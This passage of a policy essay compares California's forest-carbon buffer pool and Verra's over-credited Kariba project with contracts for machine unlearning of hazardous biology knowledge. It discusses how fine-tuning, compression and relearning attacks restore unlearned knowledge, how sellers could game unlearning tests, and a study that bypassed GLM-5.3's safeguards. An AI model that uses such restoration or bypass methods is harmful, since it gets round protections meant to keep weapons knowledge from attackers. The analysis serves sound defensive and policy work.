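These were unintentional reversals, meaning losses outside the owner's control, and all the projects in the pool share the losses. An owner who deliberately cuts down the trees is liable for breaking the agreement with the Board, which requires the owner to protect the carbon. But that liability is worth little if the owner has no money, so the pool also holds credits for bankruptcy and management failures and ends up covering some losses that the rules assign to the owner.

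The arrangement gives owners only a weak reason to prevent fires. Good fire management can lower the wildfire contribution from 4% to 2%, but an owner whose forest survives gets no further reward from the pool. Balmford and colleagues consider this a drawback of buffer pools in general.

The scores rest on little evidence. Grist, an American environmental magazine, reported in 2021 that they came from a working group of project developers and officials at a private carbon registry, which began revising its rules in 2008. The group first asked large reinsurance companies about covering the risk, without result. Matthew Hurteau, a forest ecologist, then suggested calculating each site's risk from its own history of fires. The group decided that this would cost developers too much and settled on a flat 4%. One member told the magazine that the scores were meant to be reasonable rather than precise.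 She recalled a rule of thumb that about 1% of forests burn, so 4% seemed cautious.

California adopted the scores almost unchanged in 2011. The scores did not vary by location, so a forest in rainy upstate New York got the same wildfire score as one in the dry West. The Colville reservation in Washington State received the lowest score, 2%, even though fires had burned part of the proposed project in 2015, before it earned any credits.

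### What wildfire has done to the pool

Badgley and colleagues, mostly at the research group CarbonPlan, tested whether the reserve could last 100 years. By January 2022, projects had contributed 31.0 million credits, about 6 million of them to cover wildfire. The researchers identified six projects with serious fires. For the two above, they used the official losses. For the other four, which burned in 2020 and 2021, they estimated losses from the projects' carbon records and satellite-based maps of how many trees had died. Two of these fires had no such maps, so the researchers used data from similar fires nearby.

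Estimated losses totalled 5.7 to 6.8 million credits, or 95–114% of what the programme, then less than ten years old, had set aside for a century of fires.

The researchers also looked at sudden oak death, a disease that kills tanoak trees. Twenty projects held 14.2 million tons of carbon dioxide in living tanoaks. The losses would equal 82% to 159% of the credits set aside for all diseases and insects, depending on which forests the disease reached and how many trees it killed. These estimates are more speculative than those for wildfire, because the wildfire losses had already happened, while the researchers had to assume that either half or four-fifths of the affected tanoaks would die.

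CarbonPlan has continued to track how much of the pool fire has consumed. It reported nearly a third in 2023 (CarbonPlan, 2023) and almost 40% in 2025 (Badgley, 2025, *California’s forest offset program has a reporting problem*). In July 2026, a fire burned more than half of a project in central Oregon. This will probably remove over 500,000 credits from the pool, about 2% of what remains, according to *The 2026 fire season has officially begun for California forest offset projects* (Badgley, 2026).

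Official figures can lag years behind actual losses. In 2020 the Lionshead Fire burned through a project in Oregon, and five years later neither the owner nor the Board had published the size of the loss. The Board told CarbonPlan that the owner had reported on time but that the information was not public for technical reasons. In September 2025 the Board put the pool at 28.3 million credits. Badgley estimates that counting the Lionshead loss would have reduced that figure by about 10%.

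In its 2021 account, the Board defends the scores by saying that it based them on the best information available when it wrote the rules, and that it considers new evidence whenever it updates them. It gave a similar answer to the 2022 study, according to REDD-Monitor (2022), a website critical of forest offsets. The Board also points out that the projects are spread over 29 states, so a bad fire season in one region need not affect the rest, and that new projects keep adding credits to the buffer pool.

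Defenders of the pool make two further arguments. John Nickerson, who led the working group, told *Grist* that any credit in the pool can cover any kind of loss, so using up the wildfire share does not empty the pool. This is correct, but it helps only if the other shares are larger than they need to be, and Badgley and colleagues found no sign of that. *Fall 2022 ForestLife* (2022), from Pacific Forest Trust, a conservation group that has developed forest carbon projects, says that a fire emits only 2–8% of a forest's carbon, while California's rules count the whole impact immediately. This argument is partly about timing, because dead trees keep releasing carbon as they decay.

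New projects also help the pool less than their contributions suggest. A project might contribute 18 of every 100 credits to the reserve, but a severe fire on its land could remove as many as 100 from it. Danny Cullenward, then CarbonPlan's policy director, compared the pool to a Ponzi scheme, which can pay its old investors only as long as new ones arrive. Even a pool of millions of credits can be too small to cover the losses its members should expect over a century.

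The latest estimate of that gap comes from Wu, Badgley and colleagues (2026). *Forest carbon protocols underestimate climate-driven carbon loss risks* used forest surveys, satellite data and machine learning to map the risk of natural losses across the United States outside Alaska and Hawaii. It found that the buffer pool of the largest forest programme there is probably too small by a factor of 6.3, with a range of 2.2 to 8.0. Much of the problem is that past fires are a poor guide to future ones. A UC Santa Barbara news article about the study reports that the area likely to lose carbon to wildfire at least once in the next 100 years grows from 10% to 33% when the model includes climate change.

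A pool of the right size would leave project owners with far fewer credits to sell. Projects in California contribute 8–10% of their credits for natural risks. If the factor of 6.3 applies to those contributions, they would have to rise to between 50% and 63%. The Board had announced plans to reform the pool by late 2023, but it treated changes to the forest rules as outside the scope of the 2026 amendments. The next review of those rules is due by January 2029.

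### Commitments that expire

A seller can promise to store carbon for a shorter period instead of promising a century of storage and insuring it. Groom and Venmans propose a contract in which the seller stores about three tons for 50 years to offset one emitted ton. The extra tons compensate for the limited time and the risk of failure. After 50 years, the seller has fully met the obligation. If the forest is still standing and would not survive without further payment, the owner can sell its storage again.

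A stricter arrangement would give the buyer one temporary credit for each emitted ton and require the buyer to replace it whenever it expires. In the earlier invented example, the buyer would pay $39 for the first 50 years, $104 for the next 50 and $280 for the 50 after that, because the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide keeps rising. Discounted at 3%, this endless series of payments is worth $100, the same as one permanent removal, provided that somebody is still there to pay in 50 years and in every later period. Expiring credits therefore move the long-term burden to the buyer, whereas a buffer pool leaves the risk of reversal with the projects.

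Balmford and colleagues propose adjusting the credits as evidence comes in. The seller starts with a deliberately pessimistic forecast of how quickly the carbon will escape, which lowers the value of the credits accordingly. Suppose a project has saved 1,000 tons after ten years, and 500 of them are forecast to escape over the next ten. If inspectors find at year 20 that none has escaped, the seller receives credits for those 500 tons, on top of any new savings. If more has escaped than forecast, the seller receives fewer credits in future. A shared pool covers only losses that these deductions cannot. The seller therefore has a financial reason to protect carbon that buyers have already paid for, at least while the project continues to earn credits.

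They applied the method to three typical projects: protecting a forest, growing timber, and restoring woodland in a fire-prone area. At a 3% discount rate, each credit was worth between 26% and 39% of a permanent one. Buying enough credits to match a permanent ton would cost about $80–160. Permanent underground storage cost $140 a ton on average at the time, though some suppliers charged about $1,000. Forest credits that look very cheap may therefore cost as much as permanent storage once the price reflects how long they last.

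Temporary storage may fit some purposes without such a conversion. Methane's warming effect is especially strong in the short term, so a removal that lasts a few decades resembles methane much more closely than it resembles fossil carbon dioxide. Venmans, Rickels and Groom (2025), in *Temporary carbon dioxide removals to offset methane emissions*, find that the right amount of temporary storage for a ton of methane hardly depends on the discount rate, an assumption that causes problems elsewhere. He, Riahi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary carbon dioxide removal to offset short-lived climate forcers*, also consider this kind of matching, and say that earlier attempts to equate temporary with permanent removal contradict climate science. Venmans and colleagues add that, for many forest and soil projects, a regulator can enforce 20 to 30 years of monitoring more credibly than a longer commitment.

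## Reversal, or removal that never happened

All of these arrangements assume that the carbon was ever in storage. Carbon markets have separate rules for when it was not, and a contract for unlearning needs the same distinction. A reversal is the loss of a real removal after delivery, whereas a shortfall at delivery is a certified removal that had not taken place. The model ends up with the hazardous knowledge in both cases, but a seller who removed it before an attacker restored it has a much better claim to the money than a seller who never removed it.

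### A burnt forest and an over-credited one

In 2021 the Bootleg Fire burned nearly 100,000 acres of Klamath East, an Oregon forest project in California's offset programme. *Think twice before resurrecting burned offset projects* (Badgley, 2024) reports that the damage ended the project and that the buffer pool lost 1.14 million credits. The loss was a reversal because the trees had held the carbon until the fire.

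Kariba, a forest protection project in Zimbabwe, had a different problem. It earned credits for preventing deforestation, so its developer, Carbon Green Investments, had to predict how much forest would disappear without the project. The developer based its prediction on similar land elsewhere, where people then cleared far less forest than it had expected. In 2025, Verra, the nonprofit that runs the largest carbon credit registry, concluded that 15.2 million of the 26.8 million credits it had issued for sale were excess. More than half of the credits were therefore for preventing deforestation that was never going to happen, an error that existed at delivery whether or not the forest was still standing.

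Verra has said that it could draw on its buffer pool for a reversal, and that it could require the developer to compensate for excess credits. It has since asked the developer Carbon Green Investments to buy replacement credits from other projects and cancel them, but the company had already left the registry. Badgley, Allen and Chay (2025), in *Verra doesn’t have a good solution for excess crediting*, estimate that replacing the 10.3 million excess credits that companies had already used would cost about $37 million. They see little reason to expect the developer to pay, and they doubt that Verra designed its pool to cover excess credits as well as losses from fires and droughts.

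California's regulation also separates reversal from removal that never happened. The California Air Resources Board can invalidate credits if a project overstated its carbon by more than 5%, but a reversal is explicitly not a ground for invalidation. A company that used an invalid credit normally has to replace it within six months, whereas the buffer pool covers reversals caused by fire. Making buyers replace invalid credits gives them a reason to check what they buy. This rule would suit unlearning less well, because the seller knows far more than the buyer about how it trained the model.

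### Why fast relearning points to a shortfall

Suppose that 50 steps of fine-tuning return an unlearned model to its old score on hazardous biology. The conclusion that the seller never removed the knowledge depends on four premises:

1. Apart from lucky guesses, a model's correct answers come from what its weights already held, what the new training text supplied, or what it can work out from other knowledge.
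2. The new text did not supply these answers.
3. The model could not have worked them out.
4. Nobody had changed the weights between delivery and the test.

If all four premises are true, the weights held the answers at delivery. The first is hard to dispute once the tester has corrected the score for guessing. The fourth is easy to check by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the one on the certificate. A tester can ensure the second is true by fine-tuning on some facts and testing on others, as Deeb and Roger did. A small attack budget alone makes the second premise only probable, since a few hundred examples can contain the answers to a few hundred questions. A seller is most likely to contest the third premise.

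The conclusion also needs care because what stays in the weights may not be a readable fact. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught two small models the birth cities of invented people and then applied several unlearning methods. For comparison, Kaleem included a model that had never learned the cities and models that were certain to retain them because unlearning had changed only the upper layers. Answers alone could not distinguish these two kinds of model, but relearning could. Kaleem fine-tuned each model on half of the people and tested it on the other half, with a control run using people it had never been taught about.

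The experiment also tested two ordinary unlearning methods on the larger model, RMU and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model away from the unwanted answers. Afterwards, a simple classifier that read the internal states found no more trace of the cities than in the never-taught model, or only slightly more. Yet both unlearned models relearned the cities much faster than the never-taught one, and the RMU model relearned them faster than the model that had never unlearned anything. Kaleem suggests that the weights may still be close to their old values even when no readable trace remains. The experiment covered only 48 unlearned people and models of up to 0.6 billion parameters. If the result holds more widely, a seller could truthfully report finding no trace of the knowledge in a model that could still relearn it quickly.

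### Skill that the buyer wanted to keep

The seller can object that the model could learn virology quickly even if that knowledge had been removed. The buyer asked for a model that remained good at ordinary biology, and knowing biology makes virology easier to learn.

A relearning attack can succeed even on a model that was never trained on the removed data. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) includes tests on image classifiers retrained from scratch without one of their ten classes. These models identified none of the missing class's images before the paper's relearning attack and between 12% and 54% of them afterwards, depending on the class. Features that help a model recognise nine kinds of object presumably help with a tenth. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that larger models need less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to regain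 medical knowledge. A contract that set a fixed limit of, say, 1,000 steps could therefore penalise an honest seller for delivering a more capable model.

But general skill can explain only some of what a model recovers. A model cannot use it to work out an arbitrary fact, such as which of four untested temperatures works in a procedure. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models performed normally outside biology but still lacked much of the hazardous knowledge after 10,000 training steps. If a seller's model is of similar size and recovers in 50 steps, the seller would have to explain why it learns so much faster.

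Slow relearning is also ambiguous, because relearning speed depends on the obstacles in a model as well as on what it knows. Glarou and Jaggi trained models on filtered data while repeatedly pushing them away from medical text. To match an unfiltered model at 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text with such a model as with one that was only filtered. Missing knowledge cannot explain the difference, since the model that was only filtered lacked the data too. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a related effect in networks that had learned and then suppressed the rules of an artificial grammar. These networks relearned most rules faster than a network starting from random weights, but the lowest-level rules took longer because training first had to undo the suppression.

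### Comparing with the reference model

The reference model has the general skill that the seller is entitled to keep. A tester can therefore run the same attack on both models and compare the budgets needed to reach a set hazardous score:

R = B_unlearned ÷ B_reference

B is the attack budget, measured in steps, tokens or dollars. If R is close to 1, the unlearned model is about as hard to teach as one that never saw the data. If R is far below 1, the unlearned model had a head start that general skill cannot explain. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, already describes a similar measure, the "Anamnesis Index", which compares relearning times and treats values near 1 as a sign of effective unlearning.

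In a hypothetical example, the parties agree on a target score of 60% on unpublished questions, which the reference model takes 5,000 steps to reach. R is the number of steps the delivered model takes divided by that figure. If the delivered model takes 50 steps, R is 0.01, so the attacker is spared 99% of the work and the seller's removal fell short at delivery. If it takes 4,500 steps, R is 0.9 and there is no breach.

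The contract has to tolerate some difference because reference models differ from one another. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, rebuilt their reference models several times and found that the rebuilt models differed noticeably in how well they predicted individual facts. The variation was about three and a half times as large in the least consistent of five model families as in the most consistent. Suppose three reference models in the invented example need 4,300, 5,000 and 5,600 steps. A result of 4,500 is then within the normal range, but the contract should state in advance whether a result of 2,000 counts as a full or a partial shortfall.

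In the fine-tuning attacks by Shilov and colleagues, R was about 0.14 for RMU and 1.0 for their own method, with their strictly filtered model as the reference. To check whether their own model learned slowly only because the method had damaged it, they compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general ability. In the later stages of the attack, their model relearned at about the same rate as one of these. A buyer should ask for this check, since a seller could otherwise raise R by making the model worse.

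The choice of reference model can change the verdict. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, restoring a 1.8-billion-parameter RMU model took 1.5 times less text than restoring a model trained without whole medical documents, and 13 times less than restoring one trained without the individual medical words and passages. R is therefore about 0.67 against the first reference model and 0.08 against the second. Document filtering leaves medical passages in texts about other subjects, so the first reference model already has more medical knowledge. The contract should specify the filter used for the reference model as well as the attack.

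The agreed score also has to be one that the reference model does not reach without an attack. If the model does reach it, the specification is wrong and the seller is not to blame.

### When nobody can afford a reference model

A full-size reference model costs about as much as the original training. At the hypothetical $50 million used earlier, the test would cost five times as much as the $10 million removal. It would also be pointless, because a developer who had trained such a model could release it instead of the unlearned one. Full-size comparisons will therefore be rare, and the parties will need a substitute.

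The developer could train two small models in its usual way, one with the hazardous data and one without, then apply its unlearning method to the first and calculate R. This tests the unlearning method, but the result may not hold for the full-size model. In the token-filtering study, RMU performed worse relative to filtering as the models grew, so a test on a small pair would have overstated how well RMU works on larger models.

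Another approach is to use control facts that the model never learned. Yang and Yeung compared a model's handling of unlearned facts with its handling of invented facts of the same kind. Across 45 test cases, this comparison rejected the model that still had the knowledge every time and accepted the reference model 44 times. It works only with enough control facts. With four unlearned facts and four controls, even the most suspicious ranking would occur by chance once in 70 times. A tester who screens 20 candidate models and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting any of them needs a result that would occur by chance at most once in 400 times, so no model could fail with only four controls. With 16 controls, the most suspicious ranking would occur by chance once in 4,845 times.

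For weapons knowledge, the controls could be comparable findings published after the model's training data ends. However, Yang and Yeung's version also needs a copy of the model from before it learned the facts, and no useful copy exists if the model learned them throughout its original training. A tester could instead use Kaleem's design and compare how the model relearns the unlearned facts with how it learns the controls.

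An unusually low probability for the correct answer is a warning sign that is easier to check. A model that never learned where someone was born should not rate the true city as especially unlikely. In Kaleem's larger model, RMU typically made the true city about 2,000 times less likely than it was in the never-taught model, and NPO made it billions of times less likely. The probabilities of answers about people the model had never been taught about changed much less. But a dishonest seller could adjust these probabilities. When Yang and Yeung lowered them by a fixed amount and left the knowledge intact, in 12 of the 45 cases the model passed every test that did not involve further training.

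Comparing unlearned facts with control facts also fails if the model can infer the unlearned facts from what it keeps. On a standard set of invented author biographies, even the retrained model could predict much of the supposedly missing material from the style of the rest. Yang and Yeung's screen rejected every candidate because each could predict this material better than it could predict the control facts. They conclude that a tester must be able to return the verdict "uncertified".

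The contract must then assign the burden of proof. The seller seems better placed to bear it, since it has the training data and can run the small-scale comparison. For example, the contract could presume a shortfall if held-out knowledge returns within a stated budget, unless the seller shows that a clean small model recovers about as fast. California has a similar default for missing evidence. Under its 2026 amendments, if a forest owner goes too long without a verified report after a loss, the California Air Resources Board determines the size and type of the reversal from the best information available.

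### Four hard cases

If the developer compresses the model to 4 bits per weight and its virology knowledge returns, that knowledge must have been in the delivered weights, because compression cannot create it. This is a shortfall in the removal, and the developer is at fault. The same is true if a hobbyist compresses the model, because compression is an ordinary use of an open-weight model and the developer should have tested for it. The developer has a defence only if the contract limited the promise to full precision, in which case the buyer should have paid less.

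A customer can also undo unlearning without being at fault, by fine-tuning the model on harmless data. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports that 400 ordinary training examples raised the success rate of attacks on its unlearned model to about 40%, and recommends the method only where nobody will fine-tune the model afterwards. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), several unlearned models started with low scores on hazardous content, but ordinary fine-tuning on up to 250 million tokens brought them close to the original model. The paper's own method avoids this by fine-tuning the complete model first and then removing the hazardous parts, which only the developer can do.

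Customers can restore unlearned biology answers even if they keep biology out of their fine-tuning data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that text with a similar sentence structure restored unlearned answers more effectively than text on the same topic. The seller of an open-weight model should therefore be responsible for reversal caused by ordinary fine-tuning, unless it disclosed the weakness and the buyer accepted it. The exception is a data set that teaches the subject, such as a hospital's notes on rare infections. A model that never saw the removed data would learn from those notes too, so the tester should fine-tune the reference model or its substitute on the same data.

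When a stranger restores the knowledge on purpose, the stranger is to blame for the act, but whether the seller also owes the buyer anything depends on the attack budget. If the stranger needed 50 steps and a clean model would have needed 5,000, the seller delivered a faulty product and the attack revealed the fault. If the stranger also needed about 5,000, the removal was real and this is a reversal. The seller is then not at fault, though it may still owe money if it promised that the removal would withstand an attack of that size. California's buffer pool treats strangers similarly. Grist lists illegal logging among the losses the pool covers, while owners are responsible for trees they cut down themselves. A developer should likewise be fully liable if it leaks a copy of the model from before the unlearning.

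In the last case, a new test shows that the delivered file does not do what the certificate stated. The file has not changed, so the failure was present at delivery. The seller should return money even if it acted honestly and passed every test then available, but it should not also pay a penalty. A tester who skipped agreed checks should share the cost. The seller owes nothing if the new test measures something the contract never covered, such as a larger attack budget. California's carbon offset rules make the same distinction, since an error in a project's data can invalidate its credits but a later change to the measurement rules cannot. The state has eight years to invalidate credits, or three if a second verifier with an entirely different team has confirmed the figures.

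Past failures are easier to prove for models than for forests. When Verra asked Kariba's auditors to reconsider other allegations about the project, they could only reread their original evidence, because the developer's withdrawal kept them from gathering more. The buyer of a model can still attack the delivered file. Having that file also helps when several causes are mixed. If somebody compresses, fine-tunes and then attacks a model, a tester can return to the original file and repeat each step separately. If logging and fire hit the same part of a Californian forest in one reporting period, the pool covers the loss from the fire only if a verifier confirms that the fire came after the logging and that the estimate of the fire's share is conservative.

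### Where the comparison with carbon breaks

A lost ton of carbon can be replaced by any other ton. When Klamath East burned, California could cancel 1.14 million credits from other forests because the atmosphere responds to the total. In simplified form, where c₁, c₂ and so on are the emissions from each source and h₁, h₂ and so on are the hazardous abilities of each available model:

warming depends on c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …

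an attacker's best help depends on the largest of h₁, h₂, h₃, …

Suppose attackers can download ten equally capable models that each score 30% on a test of hazardous knowledge, and somebody publishes a restored copy of one of them that scores 70%. Nobody can recall that copy, and attackers will still have it if the seller compensates by removing the same knowledge from an eleventh model. The seller can refund the price or pay for another kind of protection, such as disease surveillance, but it cannot replace the lost removal. A shared reserve for unlearning could therefore hold only money.

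A fire destroys the stored carbon, and an inspector can estimate how many tons are gone. Someone who restores a model, by contrast, changes only one copy and leaves the delivered file and all other downloads as they were. If the restored copy stays on that person's computer, nobody else gains the knowledge. Once it is published, anyone can have it, although the delivered file would still pass every test it passed before.

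A restored copy is a poor trigger for a refund because anyone, including a buyer who wants the money back, can produce one from even a perfectly clean model by training it enough. The buyer's claim should depend on how much training it took to restore the knowledge, measured by repeating the attack on the delivered file.

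## How long the seller should answer for the removal

Repeating an attack on the delivered file measures how hard it is to restore the knowledge, but the contract also has to state how long the seller is responsible. Carbon contracts state this period, the durability horizon, in years because the longer carbon is stored, the more likely it is that something like a fire will release it. A file of weights doesn't change with age, so if it withstands 10,000 steps of a certain attack today, it will withstand the same 10,000 steps in 2076.

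Reversing the removal gets cheaper as chip prices fall and training methods improve. A student may later be able to afford a training run that only a company could afford at delivery. The seller should therefore promise that the removal withstands attacks up to a stated budget. The number of years the promise covers depends on how quickly attackers become able to afford that budget.

### From a budget to a number of years

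Let C₀ be today's cost of restoring the knowledge and h the time in which that cost halves. After a time t, the cost is

C(t) = C₀ · 2^(−t/h)

The buyer then has to choose C*, the cost below which the protection is worthless to it because the people it worries about could easily pay. The horizon T is the time at which the cost has fallen to C*. Setting C(T) equal to C* and solving for T gives

T = h · log₂(C₀ ÷ C*)

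The logarithm is the number of times the restoration cost must halve to fall from today's level to C*. In a hypothetical example, restoration costs $100,000 today and C* is $1,000, so the cost has to fall by a factor of 100, which takes about 6.6 halvings. The horizon is then about 6.6 years if the cost halves every 12 months, or 3.3 years if it halves every 6 months.

Making a removal more expensive to undo extends the horizon by less than a seller might suggest. Doubling the cost of undoing it, C₀, adds only the time that cost takes to halve, which is one year at the slower rate. Making it ten times as expensive to undo extends the horizon from 6.6 years to about 10, so the buyer should not pay ten times as much for the removal.

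C* depends on who might restore the model. Once one person restores an open-weight model and publishes the copy, everyone else can download it without paying for the restoration. The buyer therefore has to consider the best-funded person likely to publish a copy, who may have far more money than a typical attacker. If that person would spend $10,000, the horizon in the example drops from 6.6 years to 3.3.

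C₀ is harder to establish, because a failed attack shows only that restoration costs more than that attack did. The fine-tuning that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood cost about $200 by one estimate. With C* at $1,000, that result supports no horizon. If the same attack failed on a model with 400 billion parameters, where it might cost $12,000, the result would support a horizon of 3.6 halvings. The cost can also drop suddenly. Qi and colleagues defeated tamper attack resistance largely by changing the settings of an existing attack, which could not have been predicted from any estimate of h.

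### How fast the cost falls

There appears to be no published measurement of h for restoring unlearned knowledge. The nearest evidence concerns the cost of training models from scratch. In a note reproduced by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reports that OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 for about $43,000 in 2019, and that by January 2026 he could train a slightly better model for about $73. The cost therefore fell 600-fold in seven years, halving about every nine months.

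Part of this drop came from cheaper hardware, which helps an attacker as much as anyone. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that the price of a given amount of computing fell roughly tenfold between 2019 and 2024. That decline alone would halve the cost of an attack every 18 months.

Better training methods may help an attacker less than they help large developers. Many of them improve a model's design, and someone restoring a model has to use the design it already has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. Restoring a model usually takes far less computing than training one, so an attacker may see only a fraction of those gains.

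Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, worked at a more relevant scale. They combined publicly known training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public data sets from the same years, and trained small models with up to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack was close to that size, at about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. Over the six years, better data reduced the computing needed to reach a given ability by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 44, which is equivalent to halving it every 13 months.

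How much of this an attacker can use depends on the data. An attacker who already has a collection of virology papers gains little from better ways of filtering the web. If only the recipes help, they and cheaper hardware together halve the cost of an attack about every 12 months, the slower rate in the invented example. If the attacker also benefits fully from better data, the cost halves in under eight months.

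Other estimates show a faster decline, although they count only the drop in computing, not the falling price of hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months from three sources, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of two to six each year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, puts that factor at 3 to 60.

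The 60 figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI tracked the training run that had used the least compute to reach each level of a general ability index, then averaged the trends using weights chosen by judgement. A LessWrong commenter thought 60 was too high but 3 too low, partly because the lower estimates ignore distillation from stronger models. Distillation could also speed up an attack, but an attacker who can get the hazardous answers from another model has little need to restore them in this one.

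The table shows the horizon for a hundredfold fall in cost, as in the invented example.

| Basis for h | Halving time | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware alone | 18 months | 10 years |
| Cheaper hardware and better small-scale recipes | 12 months | 6.6 years |
| Total cost of training GPT-2 | 9 months | 5 years |
| Sixfold yearly fall in computing, the fast end in Bengio and colleagues | 4.6 months | 2.6 years |
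| Sixtyfold yearly fall in computing, from MIRI | 2 months | 1.1 years |

The horizon is proportional to the halving time h, so a ninefold disagreement about h becomes a ninefold disagreement about the horizon. A ninefold error in C₀ has a smaller effect, moving the horizon by about three years when h is 12 months. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, surveys the estimates and advises against trusting the specific numbers.

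These figures exclude the attacker's time and skill, which may cost more than the computing in a small attack. AI agents that can set up and run fine-tuning are reducing that cost too, but nobody knows how quickly.

### The 2026 acceleration

New data from OpenAI raise the possibility that h has recently become much shorter. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on text from the company's own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post from the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the results for models released since 2022. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

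The data do not support dividing h by seven, as a cautious buyer might. They track the quality of OpenAI's best models, which the company can raise by spending more, whereas h is the halving time for the cost of reaching a fixed result. In the invented example, the division would shorten h from 12 months to 1.7 months and the horizon from 6.6 years to 11 months.

The change may also have less dramatic explanations. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its main training for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing at once. If so, the fast stretch is a one-time catch-up. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

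The parties should not fix h for the whole contract from less than a year of data. They could update it every year from the price of a standard fine-tuning job, or keep it out of the seller's promise altogether. The seller controls how thoroughly it removes the knowledge, but not the price of chips. It can promise that the delivered file withstands, say, 10²¹ operations of a specified attack, a figure that does not depend on the price of computing. The buyer then uses h only to decide how many years of that promise are worth paying for.

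### When an unprotected substitute arrives

An attacker has no reason to restore a cleaned model if an equally capable one that still has the knowledge is free to download. From then on the removal prevents little, even if it would cost a fortune to undo. If S is the time until such a substitute appears, the horizon is

the smaller of T and S

If the buyer expects a substitute in 18 months, the horizon is 18 months whether restoration costs halve every 12 months or every 6. T sets a shorter horizon only if costs halve in less than 2.7 months. Most plausible values of h therefore don't affect the horizon, and the buyer can concentrate on forecasting when the substitute will arrive.

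Recent evidence suggests that open-weight models typically catch up with proprietary ones in well under 18 months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each major open-weight release with the first publicly available proprietary model to have reached the same score on a general index. Several flagship releases were two to six months behind when their weights came out. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that a proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete.

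The lag in hacking skills is slightly longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on narrow tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched proprietary models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against a whole network, it trailed by nearly seven months. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

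These figures compare open-weight models with the best hosted ones, so they apply most directly to a buyer who pays to clean a leading hosted model. If the cleaned model is open-weight, a substitute may exist before delivery. When Amazon released the weights of its model Ergo on December 1, 2026, the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for four weeks. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash outscored Kimi on Moonshot's hacking test.

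However, a general score does not measure a model's knowledge of biological weapons. AISI warns that its hacking results do not support conclusions about other abilities. Two models with equal general scores could differ greatly in virology if one developer had filtered its training data. Before agreeing on a horizon, the buyer should have somebody run the same hazardous biology test on the leading open-weight models.

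### What if the substitutes are protected too?

The seller's removal could keep its value until restoration became cheap, but only if every other developer removed the knowledge too. This gives a buyer a reason to pay several developers instead of one. However, a single equally capable model released with the knowledge intact would be a substitute and end the protection. Suppose ten developers release comparable open-weight models within the horizon, and each has an independent 90% chance of removing the knowledge durably. The chance that all ten do so is only 35%.

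Current practice is far from that. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, but AISI also reports that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

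Regulation could lengthen the wait. According to Mozilla, policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would not recall the Chinese models people have already downloaded.

A partly protected substitute has its own restoration cost, so it doesn't have to be classed as either protected or unprotected. An attacker will choose the cheapest route to the knowledge. The horizon therefore ends when restoring the knowledge in any comparable model costs less than C*. That cost is zero for a model that never lost the knowledge.

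The seller's responsibility can end while people are still using the model, because the horizon concerns attackers, who can switch to a newer model whenever they like. No provider can change or withdraw open weights, which AISI lists as a benefit, so a hospital might run a 2026 model until 2035, but this wouldn't help attackers.

The old file still matters for someone who would misuse whatever model is at hand but would not look for another. It would matter for everyone again if the expected substitutes failed to appear or lacked the knowledge. The contract should therefore use the forecast of S to set the price, and end the seller's responsibility when a specified event occurs, such as an agreed tester finding an open-weight model that matches the original, uncleaned model on the hazardous biology test. The seller's own releases must not count, or the seller could escape its promise by publishing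 an unprotected successor.

A substitute also should not cancel claims over a shortfall at delivery. If the seller never removed the knowledge, the buyer received nothing even in the months before the substitute appeared, and may not find out for years. California gives itself up to eight years to invalidate a faulty carbon credit, and an unlearning contract could likewise allow more time for shortfall claims than for reversal claims.

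### Open-weight models

For a leading open-weight model in late 2026, the horizon is probably several months, and 18 months is a generous upper limit. It could be longer if rival developers remove the same knowledge or if open-weight models lag further behind in biology than in general ability.

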